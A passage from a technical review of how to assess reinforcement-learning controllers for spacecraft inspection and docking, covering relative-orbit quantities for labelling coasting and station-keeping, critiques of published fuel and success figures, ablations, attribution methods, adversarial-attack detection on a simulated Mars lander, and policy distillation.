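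A simple reference solution casts doubt on Oliveira and colleagues' view that this outcome was expected because climbing from the lower orbit takes more effort. The satellite weighed 650 kg, of which 150 kg was fuel, and its engine had a specific impulse of 3,000 seconds, which gives a total delta-v of about 7.7 km/s. A slow spiral from 5,000 to 40,000 km needs about 3 km/s, and aligning the two orbital planes adds only a few tenths of a km/s. The tank held more than twice the fuel the trip required, so the policy must have wasted most of it. The paper's plots support this, showing that the satellite gained height slowly at first because it was also manoeuvring to keep the other features of its orbit matched. Oliveira and colleagues suggest adding a fuel penalty, but plotting the remaining fuel beside the reward would have exposed the problem without retraining.

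## Telling station-keeping, coasting and circling apart

A deputy can finish a flight with most of its fuel because it drifted usefully around the chief, or because it stayed on one side and never observed the other. Delta-v, duration and closest approach measure the flight's performance, but an assessor cannot distinguish these two motions from them. An assessor can identify the motion from the recorded flights in four steps, none of which uses the reward.

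1. Split each flight into thrusting arcs and coasting arcs.
2. At every time step, compute a few numbers that describe the free path the deputy would follow if its thrusters stopped.
3. Compare how those numbers change with how they would change on a coast, and label each stretch of flight.
4. Count the labels over many starting states and seeds.

Station-keeping here means holding a fixed position relative to the chief. The figures below are calculated from the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations for the inspection task, with a 12 kg deputy and $n = 0.001027$ radians per second, which gives an orbital period of about 6,118 seconds.

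### Splitting a flight into arcs

The first step is to determine from the logged thrust commands when the deputy is thrusting. A network with continuous outputs almost never returns exactly zero, so the assessor has to choose a threshold below which thrust counts as zero. That threshold must be low, because the forces that matter near a chief are tiny. Holding a deputy 100 m above the chief takes 3.8 millinewtons, about 0.4 per cent of what a 1 N thruster can deliver. A threshold of 1 per cent of full thrust would misclassify this hold as a coast.

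A safer test is to take the state at the start of a supposed coast, calculate where the deputy would drift without thrust, and compare the result with the log. For the 100 m hold, the calculated position after ten minutes is 60 m from the recorded one, so the deputy was thrusting.

On/off thrusters cause the opposite problem. Suppose each axis can fire only at 0.1 N or not at all, in steps of 10 seconds. One firing changes the velocity by 0.083 m/s, and holding position 100 m above the chief takes a firing roughly every 263 seconds. The thrusters are off in about 25 steps out of 26, while the deputy moves up and down by less than 3 m. The deputy coasts between firings, but overall it is station-keeping. Labels therefore need a window longer than a single coast, perhaps a quarter of an orbit.

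### The numbers that describe a free path

A coasting deputy moves around an ellipse whose centre may itself be sliding forwards or backwards along the chief's orbit. Three numbers, computed from position and velocity at any instant, fix the centre and size of this ellipse:

$$x_c = 4x + \frac{2\dot{y}}{n}, \qquad y_c = y - \frac{2\dot{x}}{n}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\left(3x + \frac{2\dot{y}}{n}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\dot{x}}{n}\right)^2}$$

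The centre lies at $(x_c, y_c)$, and $\rho$ is the in-plane amplitude, the distance the deputy moves above and below the centre. It moves twice as far forwards and backwards, so the ellipse always has proportions of 2:1. A phase angle $\theta$ gives the deputy's place on it:

$$x = x_c + \rho\cos\theta, \qquad y = y_c - 2\rho\sin\theta$$

*The Delicate Dance of Orbital Rendezvous* (2019) describes the deputy as moving as if a spring tied it to the moving centre. (That paper's $x$ and $y$ are swapped relative to those used here.) *Testing Spacecraft Formation Flying with Crazyflie Drones as Satellite Surrogates* (2024) points out that sideways motion has no effect on the in-plane motion, so it can tilt the path but cannot stop it from being an ellipse. The amplitude of the sideways motion is $\sqrt{z^2 + (\dot{z}/n)^2}$.

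On a coast, $x_c$ and $\rho$ stay constant, $\theta$ advances at the rate $n$, and the centre slides along the orbit at

$$\dot{y}_c = -\tfrac{3}{2}\,n\,x_c$$

Both $x_c$ and $\rho$ are constant in a forced hold as well as in a coast, so the assessor also has to check whether $y_c$ and the phase change as they would in a coast. For a deputy that thrusts to stay 100 m above the chief, $x_c$ is always 400 m and $\rho$ is always 300 m. If it were coasting with those values, $y_c$ would fall by 0.62 m every second and the phase would advance, but in the hold both stay constant.

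These numbers are also very sensitive to velocity. A forward burn of 1 cm/s raises $x_c$ by 19 m, after which the deputy falls back by about 184 m per orbit. This sensitivity makes the numbers useful for detecting small burns, but in flight data an error of 1 mm/s in the measured velocity shifts $x_c$ by 2 m.

The formulas assume that the chief's orbit is circular. *Constrained Spacecraft Relative Motion Planning Exploiting Periodic Natural Motion Trajectories and Invariance* (2017) reports that 79 per cent of satellite orbits are nearly circular, with an eccentricity below 0.025. An assessor needs different quantities for the rest.

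### Attaching the labels

| Behaviour | Thrust | $x_c$ | $y_c$ | Phase $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free hold, ahead of or behind the chief | None | 0 | Fixed | Undefined, since $\rho = 0$ |
| Free ellipse | None | 0 | Fixed | Advances at $n$ |
| Free drift | None | Constant, not 0 | Slides at $-1.5\,n\,x_c$ | Advances at $n$ |
| Forced hold, above or below the chief | Steady or pulsed | Constant, $4x$ | Fixed | Stuck at 180° or 0° |
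| Forced circle | Almost constant | Swings widely | Swings widely | Irregular |

In practice, "0" and "fixed" need tolerances, which should come from the mission. The centre moves by $3\pi x_c$ per orbit, so if the operator can accept 10 m of drift per orbit, $x_c$ must be within about 1 m of zero. In a pulsed hold, $y_c$ is fixed only on average. With the 0.1 N thrusters above, it drifts back by 162 m between firings, and each firing restores it.

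A free ellipse is a circumnavigation only if it goes around the chief, which in the orbital plane means $|y_c| < 2\rho$. Otherwise, the deputy loops around an empty point ahead of or behind the chief. A forced circle can be tested directly by checking whether the line from the chief to the deputy turns through a full 360°. A hold to one side of the orbital plane looks like a free hold in this table, so telling them apart also requires checking $z$. Some motion, such as a docking policy's inward spiral, will fit no row, so the count needs a separate category for it.

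The first row is the exception to Pilone and Bucchioni's claim that an inspector has no rest state. *Dual-Actuation Emulation of Scaled Relative Orbital Dynamics on a Free-Flyer* (2026) makes a similar claim, although its own condition for a path without drift, $\dot{y} = -2nx$, holds for a deputy at rest directly ahead of or behind the chief. But an error of 1 mm/s along the orbit carries the deputy 18 m away in one revolution, so a real spacecraft parked there would still need an occasional correction.

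### What each behaviour costs

The fuel a spacecraft needs to stay still depends on its direction from the chief. Above or below the chief, its thrusters have to cancel an acceleration of $3n^2x$, which takes a delta-v of $6\pi n x$ over an orbit of $2\pi/n$ seconds. To one side, the acceleration is $n^2z$ and the delta-v per orbit is $2\pi n z$.

| Behaviour | Delta-v (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| Hold 100 m above or below the chief | 1.94 m/s per orbit |
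| Hold 100 m to one side | 0.65 m/s per orbit |
| Hold 100 m ahead or behind | 0 |
| Free ellipse, 50 m above and below, 100 m ahead and behind | 0 |
| Forced circle of 100 m radius in the orbital plane, one circuit in a quarter of an orbit | 1.95 m/s per circuit |

The last figure, 1.95 m/s, adds up the thrust on the separate axes, as the inspection studies do. A spacecraft with one engine that it could point in any direction would need about 1.5 m/s. The direction of flight makes a bigger difference, since the 1.95 m/s assumes circling in the same direction as a free ellipse, and going the other way takes 5.2 m/s. Circling more slowly still takes thrust, because the natural shape in this plane is the 2:1 ellipse. At one circuit per orbit, the deputy needs 1.2 m/s to bend its path into a circle.

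Two rows of the table, a hold and an ellipse, use no delta-v, so delta-v cannot distinguish them, but surface coverage can. From 100 m directly ahead, the deputy can view at most 45 per cent of a spherical chief of 10 m radius, however long it stays there. On the ellipse, it can view at least 98 per cent of the surface, missing only small caps at the poles. If the task doesn't involve viewing the surface, the shape of the path distinguishes them instead, since $\rho$ is zero for the hold and 50 m for the ellipse.

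Sunlight complicates the coverage test. In the inspection task, the Sun goes around the chief once per orbit, in the same direction as a deputy on a free ellipse. A deputy that starts between the Sun and the chief stays within about 20° of the Sun's direction and sees every side of the chief in daylight. If it starts opposite the Sun, it faces the chief's dark side for the whole orbit. The two flights have the same $x_c$, $y_c$ and $\rho$ and differ only in their phase relative to the Sun.

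Distance from the chief is also a poor way to tell these behaviours apart. A deputy that stays 100 m away might be parked ahead of the chief, thrusting to remain above it, or coasting around it. The coasting path is a tilted circle, with $\rho = 50$ m and a sideways motion of $z = \sqrt{3}\,x$. It crosses the chief's orbit twice per circuit, 100 m ahead and 100 m behind, so a small error that makes the whole path drift along the orbit could eventually make the deputy hit the chief. If the sideways motion instead peaks whenever $x$ passes through zero, the path winds around the orbit without crossing it, and a slow drift along the orbit does no harm. Both paths are free circumnavigations, so the timing of the sideways motion is worth recording alongside the label if thruster failure is a concern.

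### How much learned policies coast

Published descriptions of learned motion often rest on a few plotted flights, which can mislead. Van Wijk and colleagues conclude from their plots that the inspector uses its thrusters "sparsely" and exploits natural motion. Its delta-v of 18.08 m/s over 3,217 seconds gives an average acceleration about 18 times that needed to hold position 100 m above the chief. The average force is about 2 per cent of the three axes' combined maximum, which may be why it looked sparse on a plot scaled to full thrust. Moving from rest 50 m above the chief onto a free ellipse around it takes a single burn of 0.10 m/s. A real inspection needs more because of the lighting and the random starts, but the controller was still steering far more than orbital motion required.

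*Investigating the Impact of Choice on Deep Reinforcement Learning for Space Controls* (Hamilton, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2024), a later study by the same group, describes that inspector differently, as often using a little fuel at every step. The researchers tested whether a policy coasts more when "no thrust" is easier to choose. They trained inspection and docking policies with either continuous thrust or a fixed set of 3 to 101 evenly spaced thrust levels per axis, always including zero. Choosing at random turns all three axes off once in 27 tries with three levels, and about once in a million with 101. They ran every experiment with a maximum thrust of 1 N and of 0.1 N, using ten seeds for each set-up and 100 test flights for each trained policy.

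Their charts show that nearly all commands in the 1 N inspection runs were zero or very close to it. With 0.1 N, inspectors mostly chose either zero or full thrust. In docking, the commands formed a bell curve around zero. For continuous policies, however, "zero" means the middle of 101 bins, which at 1 N covers thrusts up to 10 millinewtons. The 100 m hold needs less than half that force, so the chart cannot show whether those policies were coasting or station-keeping.

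The fuel figures give a better estimate of time spent coasting for the policies with three levels. One firing on one axis at 0.1 N uses 0.083 m/s, so the average of 5.17 m/s is about 62 firings in a flight of 335 steps. Even if no two firings coincided, all thrusters were off for about four-fifths of the steps. At 1 N, the same calculation gives about nine firings in 309 steps, so at least 97 per cent of steps had no thrust. The 1 N inspectors still used more fuel, 7.18 m/s, because each firing was ten times as strong, so the share of time spent coasting can't replace delta-v as a measure of fuel use.

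| Inspection set-up | Delta-v (m/s) | Points seen, of 99 | Success as reported | Success over all flights (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 1 N | 13.0 | 95.8 | 45% | 47% |
| 5 levels, 1 N | 6.2 | 98.3 | 63% | 57% |
| 3 levels, 1 N | 7.2 | 96.4 | 47% | 48% |
| Continuous, 0.1 N | 10.8 | 99.0 | 100% | 75–100% |
| 3 levels, 0.1 N | 5.2 | 96.7 | 46% | 48% |
| 101 levels, 0.1 N | 5.8 | 89.1 | 0% | 0–25% |

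The last column is an estimate that includes the flights the interquartile mean leaves out. The reported success rates are all multiples of 1/500, which suggests that each one averages the middle 500 of a set-up's 1,000 pooled flights. If so, a set-up with a reported rate of 100 per cent could have had up to 250 failures.

Hamilton and colleagues call three thrust levels at 0.1 N the optimal set-up for inspection because it had the highest reward and lowest fuel use among the 0.1 N policies. However, it missed at least one point in roughly half of its flights. Continuous thrust at 0.1 N used twice as much fuel but was much more reliable. Making it easy to coast saved fuel, but partly because the deputy left some inspections unfinished.

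Docking favoured fine control. Policies with three thrust levels almost never docked, at either maximum thrust, and in typical flights they were still approaching when time ran out at 2,000 seconds. At 0.1 N, policies with five levels had a reported success rate of 100 per cent, against 84 per cent for continuous thrust, but used 6.6 times as much fuel. The absolute fuel figures for docking cannot be right. In 13 of the 24 docking set-ups, the average delta-v exceeds what the thrusters could have delivered at full force throughout the flight, given the stated mass and one-second time step. Using the inspection task's time step in the formula would inflate the figures tenfold, which would explain the discrepancy. If that is the cause, the ranking still holds, but the figures are too high to use for sizing a fuel tank.

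In the example flights, continuous policies produced smooth curves, while inspectors with three thrust levels at 1 N jerked back and forth. In docking, the policies with fixed levels switched rapidly between them. Frequent switching splits a log into hundreds of very short arcs, which is another reason to label windows rather than single arcs.

### Passive circling against learned transfers

None of this shows whether an inspector should circle passively or steer. Aurand, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Autonomous Inspection Regimes*, compared three strategies for teams of three inspectors working about 200 m from a model of NASA's Aura satellite. In a point hold, each inspector stays in one place. In natural motion circumnavigation, each coasts along an ellipse around the satellite. In the third strategy, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses a sequence of waypoints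 and transfers between them.

Each strategy had 30 trials on a target that kept the same orientation in Hill's frame and 30 on one that tumbled at about 50 turns per orbit. The simulated Earth blocked all sunlight for a third of the orbit. A mission ended in success once the team had seen 85 per cent of the target's points, or in failure after one orbit.

| Strategy | Delta-v, steady target (m/s) | Delta-v, tumbling target (m/s) | Surface seen, steady | Surface seen, tumbling |
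|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point hold | 7.55 | 6.83 | 69% | 80% |
| Free ellipses | 4.83 | 5.12 | 41% | 52% |
| Learned waypoints | 4.54 | 5.68 | 67% | 79% |

The fuel figures appear to be totals for the team. Holding one inspector at 200 m for an orbit takes at most 3.8 m/s by the formula above, so 7.55 m/s fits three inspectors much better than one.

Inspectors following free ellipses used about as much fuel as those flown by the learned policy, with no statistically significant difference for either target, and saw far less. Following an ellipse takes no fuel, but reaching it does. Here the inspectors started at random positions that the plan had not allowed for, and they also had to correct their paths along the way. A fuel budget that counts passive circling as free should therefore include the entry manoeuvre.

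The comparison puts the passive plans at a disadvantage. Aurand and colleagues chose them in a simpler simulation, with a spherical target, on/off lighting, no shadow from the Earth and no entry manoeuvre, whereas the learned policy had trained on the real shape of Aura. The policy had disadvantages too, because its training included neither the Earth's shadow nor uncertainty about the target's rotation. The results show that a passive plan made for one situation transfers badly to another. They give little indication of how well free ellipses could do if someone planned them for Aura and its lighting, and in particular for the right phase relative to the Sun.

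More surprisingly, the point hold inspected as much of the target as the learned policy did, though it used 66 per cent more fuel for the steady target and 20 per cent more for the tumbling one. A tumbling target turns its sides towards the inspector one after another, so the inspector can move much less and still see them. If the holding points had been directly ahead of and behind the target, staying there would have used almost no fuel, though the light might have been worse.

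Parking or coasting is right for some jobs, so an assessor should not mark a controller down for it. Parking ahead of the chief suits a target that rotates, a task that concerns only one face, or a wait between tasks. A free ellipse suits repeated looks at a target that does not rotate, if the light is right and time is not short. Aurand and colleagues also note that engineers can check a passive plan for safety before the mission, because they know the whole path in advance. The learned policy chooses its waypoints in response to events, so its path is harder to predict, but it can correct for unplanned conditions. If an inspector coasts when the task requires steering, or steers when it could coast, the next step is to find out what in its inputs or training led to that.

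### Finding starts that show varied behaviour

Random starts show what a policy usually does, but they may miss a pattern that occurs only in a small part of the starting region. In *Surrogate Fitness Metrics for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Altmann, Davignon and colleagues (2025) search for such patterns with REACT (Revealing Evolutionary Action Consequence Trajectories), which uses an evolutionary algorithm to look for starting states that lead to different behaviour, without changing the policy.

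Each starting state is a string of bits. The search begins with ten random strings, runs the policy from each and scores the resulting trajectories. It then creates new strings by flipping single bits and by joining parts of two good strings, runs the policy again and keeps the ten with the best scores. After 40 rounds, an analyst has ten flights to look at. The score of a trajectory $\tau$, given the set $\mathcal{T}$ of trajectories already in the collection, is

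$$F(\tau, \mathcal{T}) = D_g(\tau, \mathcal{T}) + \min_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \left\lVert \begin{pmatrix} D_l(\tau) \\ C(\tau) \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} D_l(t) \\ C(t) \end{pmatrix} \right\rVert$$

- $D_g$, global diversity, is the distance in space between this trajectory and the most similar one in the collection.
- $D_l$, local diversity, is the share of all possible positions that the trajectory visits.
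- $C$, certainty, is the average probability that the policy gave to the actions it took. A low value indicates a policy that wavers between options.

A trajectory scores well if it goes somewhere new, or if its coverage and certainty differ from those of every other trajectory in the collection.

Altmann and colleagues tested REACT on two small grid worlds and a simulated robot arm, not on spacecraft. They scored each set of ten runs by fidelity, which is higher when the runs' total rewards are more spread out. In the simpler grid world, REACT scored 0.74 against 0.36 for random starts. On the arm, it did much better than random starts for a policy early in training (0.84 against 0.11) but slightly worse for the fully trained one (0.14 against 0.17). The fully trained arm behaved almost identically from every starting position, so there was little variety to find. A spacecraft controller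 close to approval would also be fully trained, so these results give no reason to expect REACT to improve fidelity there.

Fidelity is an odd measure for this purpose, though, because it depends on reward. Two flights with the same total reward add nothing to it, even if their motion is entirely different. On the fully trained arm, REACT's flights covered a visibly larger part of the workspace than the random ones, but fidelity did not reflect this.

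An assessor would have to change how REACT compares trajectories before using it on spacecraft. REACT measures distance between positions and ignores velocity and the order of events, so it treats a forced circle flown clockwise and the same circle flown anticlockwise as identical, although one uses 2.7 times as much fuel as the other. It also deletes repeated states, which reduces an hour of perfect station-keeping to a single point. Comparing $x_c$, $y_c$, $\rho$, phase and thrust over time would avoid both problems, but nobody appears to have tried this.

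### Counting the patterns

The table of labels covers only the patterns its designer thought of. Clustering, which groups similar trajectories automatically, could reveal others. Air traffic researchers have used it for years. *Trajectory Clustering and an Application to Airspace Monitoring* (2010), for example, resamples aircraft tracks, reduces each to a few numbers with principal component analysis, and then groups them. No published study seems to have clustered the flights of learned spacecraft policies. According to the air traffic paper, there is also no well-defined measure of whether a clustering is good, so someone still has to look at each group and decide what behaviour it shows.

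Clustering on raw positions would work badly, because it would put flights that start on opposite sides of the chief in different groups even if both deputies did the same thing. The relative-orbit quantities largely avoid this problem. All free ellipses centred on the chief have $x_c$ and $y_c$ near zero, wherever the deputy started.

The final counts should come only from random starts. REACT and similar searches find useful examples, but they select for unusual flights, so the proportions in their results don't measure how often a pattern occurs. About 300 random starts give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a pattern that occurs in 1 per cent of flights.

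Counting each seed separately is also important. If ten networks from the same training set-up hold position in half of all their flights and circle in the other half, each network might do both, depending on where it starts, or five might always hold and five always circle. The pooled count is the same in both cases. In the first, the operator has to find out which starts lead to which behaviour, whereas in the second, the choice of network determines the behaviour before launch.

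## Finding out what the behaviour depends on

Counting labels might show that a controller circles the chief in nine flights out of ten, but not why. The most reliable way to find out is to change one thing, keep everything else the same and measure the behaviour again. An engineer can change the training set-up and train new policies to see how the design affects behaviour. An assessor with a finished policy can fly it unchanged in different conditions to see what that particular network relies on.

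### Why some inspectors don't coast

Pilone and Bucchioni simulated inspector spacecraft and varied their actions, state and planning horizon one at a time. The target was a sphere of 50 m radius in a circular orbit 400 km up, and the camera could inspect only sunlit surface. Every variant reached 98 per cent coverage, so Pilone and Bucchioni compared the variants on fuel and safety.

In one version of the task, the controller chooses among 30 viewpoints on fuel-free paths around the target and reaches each one with two burns. The simplest experiment used a classical planner, which calculates its route without learning. Giving the planner the option to drift cut its delta-v from 6.8 to 3.4 m/s per episode, and it drifted in 63 per cent of its decisions.

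Drifting helps only if the state records where the drift led. The viewpoints form a grid, and a drift leaves the deputy between grid points. When the state held only the last commanded viewpoint, the planner calculated its next transfer from the wrong position, and the deputy entered the keep-out zone in 32.5 per cent of episodes. A simple learned controller, which stores a value for each state and action in a table, drifted in only 1.3 per cent of its decisions and used 12.6 m/s. Training had penalised it for collisions, and safe and dangerous drifts looked identical in its state, so the best it could do was avoid both. This controller needed a state that recorded where drifts led, but an assessor who saw only the flights would probably conclude that it needed more training.

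The other version of the task uses a network trained with PPO that commands a change of velocity every 10 seconds. It still used 8 to 12 m/s after several changes to its reward and actions, and it chose an explicit coast action less than 1 per cent of the time. Pilone and Bucchioni then extended the credit window, which is how far into the future training counts an action's effects, to one orbital period. Fuel use roughly halved, to under 6 m/s, with the same coverage over several seeds.

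They cite generalised advantage estimation, a standard part of PPO, in which the estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected is

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's prediction of future reward, $\delta_t$ is the error in that prediction at step $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly later errors stop counting. The sum reaches about $1/(1-\gamma\lambda)$ steps ahead. Hamilton and colleagues trained their inspectors with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda \approx 0.93$, which gives about 12 steps, or two minutes. That is 2 per cent of an orbit, while the benefits of a coast build up over a large part of one. The critic's predictions add some information from further ahead, but the discount factor limits them to roughly 17 minutes. A short window might explain why van Wijk and colleagues'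 inspector, which had the same discount factor, steered so much more than orbital motion required. Retraining it with a longer window would test this.

The PPO policy was still unreliable, failing in around 7 per cent of episodes per seed. In the study, keep-out entries stopped only when a separate safety filter checked the commands.

### Probing a learned model of the world

Pilone and Bucchioni also tried DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on flights that the model predicts. With the same task and reward, DreamerV3 used 22 to 33 m/s, whatever reward weights and prediction lengths they tried.

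To find out why, they cut the delta-v by 72 per cent and found that the total reward predicted by the learned model hardly changed. The model had dropped the fuel term, so a policy trained inside it was not rewarded for saving fuel. Watching the deputy fly would not have located the fault so precisely.

The probe has no baseline to compare against, though. If the fuel penalty was small compared with the reward for coverage, even an accurate model would have predicted little change. Making the same cut in the real simulator would show how much the true reward changes, and the difference between the true and predicted changes would measure what the model had lost.

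Pilone and Bucchioni argue that the choice of algorithm is the least informative part of the design, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. DreamerV3 used at least nearly four times as much fuel as PPO with the long window, while the drift option only halved the planner's fuel. They answer that the algorithm matters through what it can represent, and the probe supports that in this one case. But the paper is short and based entirely on simulation, takes the planner results from a companion paper, and doesn't give the number of seeds, so the direction of each effect is more trustworthy than its size.

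### Removing sensors, alone and together

Hamilton and colleagues compared policies given every combination of three extra inputs: the number of points seen so far, the Sun's angle, and the direction of a cluster of unseen points. Grouping the results for these eight configurations by whether the policy received the count makes the pattern easier to see.

| Other extra inputs | Success without count | Success with count | Delta-v without count (m/s) | Delta-v with count (m/s) |
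|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 4% | 13.6 | 56.3 |
| Sun's angle | 16% | 0% | 8.2 | 52.8 |
| Direction of unseen points | 58% | 28% | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| Both | 71% | 48% | 3.2 | 5.2 |

Adding the count lowered the success rate every time. The effect of the other two inputs depended on what else the policy received. Adding the Sun's angle alone cut success from 83 to 16 per cent, but adding it to policies that already received the direction of unseen points raised success from 58 to 71 per cent.

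Such interactions can mislead an experimenter who removes one input at a time. The policies with none of the three inputs succeeded most often, but removing only the direction of unseen points from the full set reduces success from 48 per cent to zero, which makes that input look indispensable. The experimenter therefore has to test inputs in combination, at least those that carry related information.

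The policies without extra inputs succeeded but used more fuel than those given the Sun's angle and the direction of unseen points. Hamilton and colleagues describe the difference as approximately three times more, but their figures of 13.6 and 3.2 m/s give a ratio of 4.2. The policies without the extra inputs also varied more between seeds, as the two very different flight paths described earlier showed. Their flights lasted about 606 steps, almost exactly one orbit, against 342 steps for the policies with them. This suggests a cruder strategy, in which a policy with no record of what it has seen keeps moving until the Sun has lit every side.

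### What the count may have changed

The policies that received the count of unseen points without their direction behaved strangely. With the count alone, they used 56.3 m/s in about 275 steps, four-fifths of what the thrusters could deliver by firing constantly. Most of these flights ended long before the time limit with points still unseen, so the deputy must have hit the chief or left the 800 m region. It probably left, because the points and fuel alone account for a total reward of about 3.4, close to the reported 3.3, and a collision would have subtracted another 1.

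The count may not be the direct cause. As in the original inspection task, the weight on fuel starts near zero and rises only after training updates in which average coverage exceeded 90 per cent. It reaches its maximum after 1,980 such updates, and the whole run has only about 3,300 updates. The finished count-only policies covered 90 of the 99 points, just above the threshold, so they may have trained with almost no fuel penalty. Adding an input would then also have changed the reward. The final weight in each run would show whether this happened, and repeating the experiment with the same schedule of weights for every configuration would separate the effect of the input from that of the reward.

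Hamilton and colleagues also tested changes that should hardly matter. They gave some policies the chief's position and velocity relative to the deputy instead of the deputy's relative to the chief, which only reverses the signs. In another variant, they recalculated the direction of unseen points from the deputy's position. Success stayed between 63 and 74 per cent across the four versions. The largest difference in fuel, 15 per cent, came from changing position and velocity but not the direction of unseen points. Harmless changes like these are useful in any such study because they indicate how large a difference has to be before it means much.

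Each configuration had its own networks, so these results show how the inputs affect training, but not which inputs a particular network uses. For example, the policies given the Sun's angle and the direction of unseen points circled the chief clockwise in the plotted flights. Both the Sun and a deputy on a free ellipse also go round the chief clockwise, so these policies could have been following the light or saving fuel. An assessor could take one trained network and shift the Sun's angle it receives by 90° while leaving the simulated Sun where it is. If the path changes, the network uses that input. Retraining with a Sun that moves the other way would then show whether the direction of circling comes from the lighting or from orbital motion.

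### Dividing a command among its inputs

Retraining takes a lot of computing, and someone has to choose which inputs to test. Attribution methods offer a shortcut. They take a single command from a finished policy and divide the credit for it among the inputs. Many of them use Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, give the value for input $i$ out of $n$ as

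$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all inputs, $C$ is any group of inputs that doesn't include $i$, and $v(C)$ is the average command when only the inputs in $C$ are known. The formula adds the inputs one by one in every possible order and averages how much the average command changes when $i$ is added.

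Suppose a braking policy has two inputs, distance and speed, and brakes with 1 N only when the deputy is both close and fast. In its recorded flights, the four combinations of close or far and fast or slow are equally common, so the average command is 0.25 N. At a moment when the deputy is close and fast, knowing only that it is close raises the average to 0.5 N, as does knowing only that it is fast. Knowing both raises it to 1 N. Distance therefore adds 0.25 N if it comes first and 0.5 N if it comes second, which averages to 0.375 N. The same calculation gives 0.375 N for speed. The two contributions add up to 0.75 N, the difference between the actual command of 1 N and the average of 0.25 N.

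The number of groups doubles with each added input. An inspection policy with eleven inputs has 2,048 groups, which a computer can handle. But a camera image has far too many pixels for an exact calculation, so software uses approximations.

Qian and colleagues tested their method on two Atari games, MsPacman and RoadRunner, and on LunarLander, a simple two-dimensional landing game whose results aren't evidence about spacecraft. For the Atari games, a network first compressed each image into 16 numbers with no obvious meaning, so the analysis could show that feature 13 matters but not what it represents. LunarLander's inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle, so its attributions are much easier to interpret. The inspection policy's inputs are also physical quantities.

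### Detecting attacks on a planetary lander

One practical use of attribution in simulated spacecraft control has been to detect adversarial attacks. Wang and Aouf (2024), in *Efficient adversarial attacks detection for deep reinforcement learning-based autonomous planetary landing GNC*, trained a controller to land at a site in Jezero Crater on Mars using only camera images of 24 by 24 pixels. Without interference, it landed successfully in all 300 test episodes, touching down within 5 m of the target at less than 2 m/s.

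They then attacked the images with the fast gradient sign method,

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L\big)$$

which changes every colour value in the image $x$ by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the network's error $L$ the most. The attacks began at a random moment and lasted 30 steps or until touchdown.

To detect attacked images, Wang and Aouf calculated how much each of 16 internal image features contributed to each of the three thrust commands. A second network, trained on 48,000 sets of these 48 contributions, learned to tell attacked images from clean ones. Wang and Aouf flew 30 landings at each attack strength.

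| Change to each colour value, out of 255 | Successful landings | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0% | 99.64% |
| 15 | 3.33% | 99.76% |
| 10 | 20% | 99.39% |
| 5 | 40% | 98.94% |
| 1 | 100% | 84.0% |

The average accuracy is 96.35 per cent. (The paper also gives an average landing rate of 48.67 per cent, but the five rates average 32.67.) The detector was weakest where the attack did no harm, which is reassuring. However, the accuracy covers clean images as well as attacked ones. If a landing took 150 steps and 30 of them were under attack, a detector that never raised an alarm would still be right 80 per cent of the time. The 84 per cent accuracy may therefore be little better than having no detector. An assessor would need separate figures for missed attacks and false alarms.

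ESA's *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024), a summary of the same landing project, reports a harder test. A 30-step attack first pushed the lander into unfamiliar states, where the detector had to distinguish attacked images from genuine but unusual ones. Accuracy fell to 90.16 per cent, or 92.92 per cent with a newer type of network. The landing tests used only simulated images, but the project used real ones for a separate system that estimates a target's position during a rendezvous. For that system, the detector was right 96.29 per cent of the time when the attack altered the images digitally, but 80 per cent when a projector cast the attack pattern onto the target.

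An alarm like this works as long as attacks change the attributions in a recognisable way, even if the attributions are wrong. A high detection rate is therefore no evidence that they identify the real causes of a command. Wang and Aouf also didn't compare the detector with one that reads the 16 features directly, so it is unclear how much the attributions add. They didn't study what the lander should do once the alarm goes off.

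The attacks changed each colour value in the image by 5 out of 255, which was meant to be invisible to people, and cut successful landings from 100 to 40 per cent. The controller evidently depends on fine visual patterns that nobody would have listed among its inputs.

### Replacing the network with a readable rule

Distillation is a search for a simple rule that makes the same decisions as the network. The rule might be a decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions about the inputs), a weighted sum or a few lines of code. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step procedure.

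1. Run the original network and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a simple rule to these records.
3. Run the simple rule and record what the network would have done in each state that the rule reaches.
4. Add these to the records, fit a new rule and repeat.

Stopping after step 2 is behavioural cloning, which can fail in states that its examples don't cover. Repeating steps 3 and 4 supplies the missing examples. Kohler and colleagues found that this repetition worked better than plain cloning on standard control problems and simulated robots.

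They produced about 40,000 simple policies in this way. On the standard control problems, which include LunarLander, the simple policies almost always matched the original networks. On simulated robots and Atari games, they did worse on average. The type of rule that best balanced simplicity and reward varied by task. It was a tree for Pong and a very small neural network for LunarLander. Simple policies solved a robot task with 17 inputs, but none solved a game with 180. The inspection policy's eleven inputs are within the range that worked, although these experiments didn't include orbital dynamics.

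The usual measure of a copy is its fidelity, the share of states $S$ in which the copy $\hat{\pi}$ chooses the same action as the original $\pi$:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

High fidelity can be misleading, because a copy that agrees with the original policy in most states can still perform very differently. Qian and colleagues made two copies of one LunarLander policy. A decision tree agreed with the original in 78.0 per cent of states but earned only 45.6 per cent of its reward. A copy based on logistic regression, which compares weighted sums of the inputs, agreed in 73.0 per cent of states and earned 198.4 per cent of the original's reward. Neither copy explains the original well, and an assessor who studied the second would be studying a much better controller than the one under test.

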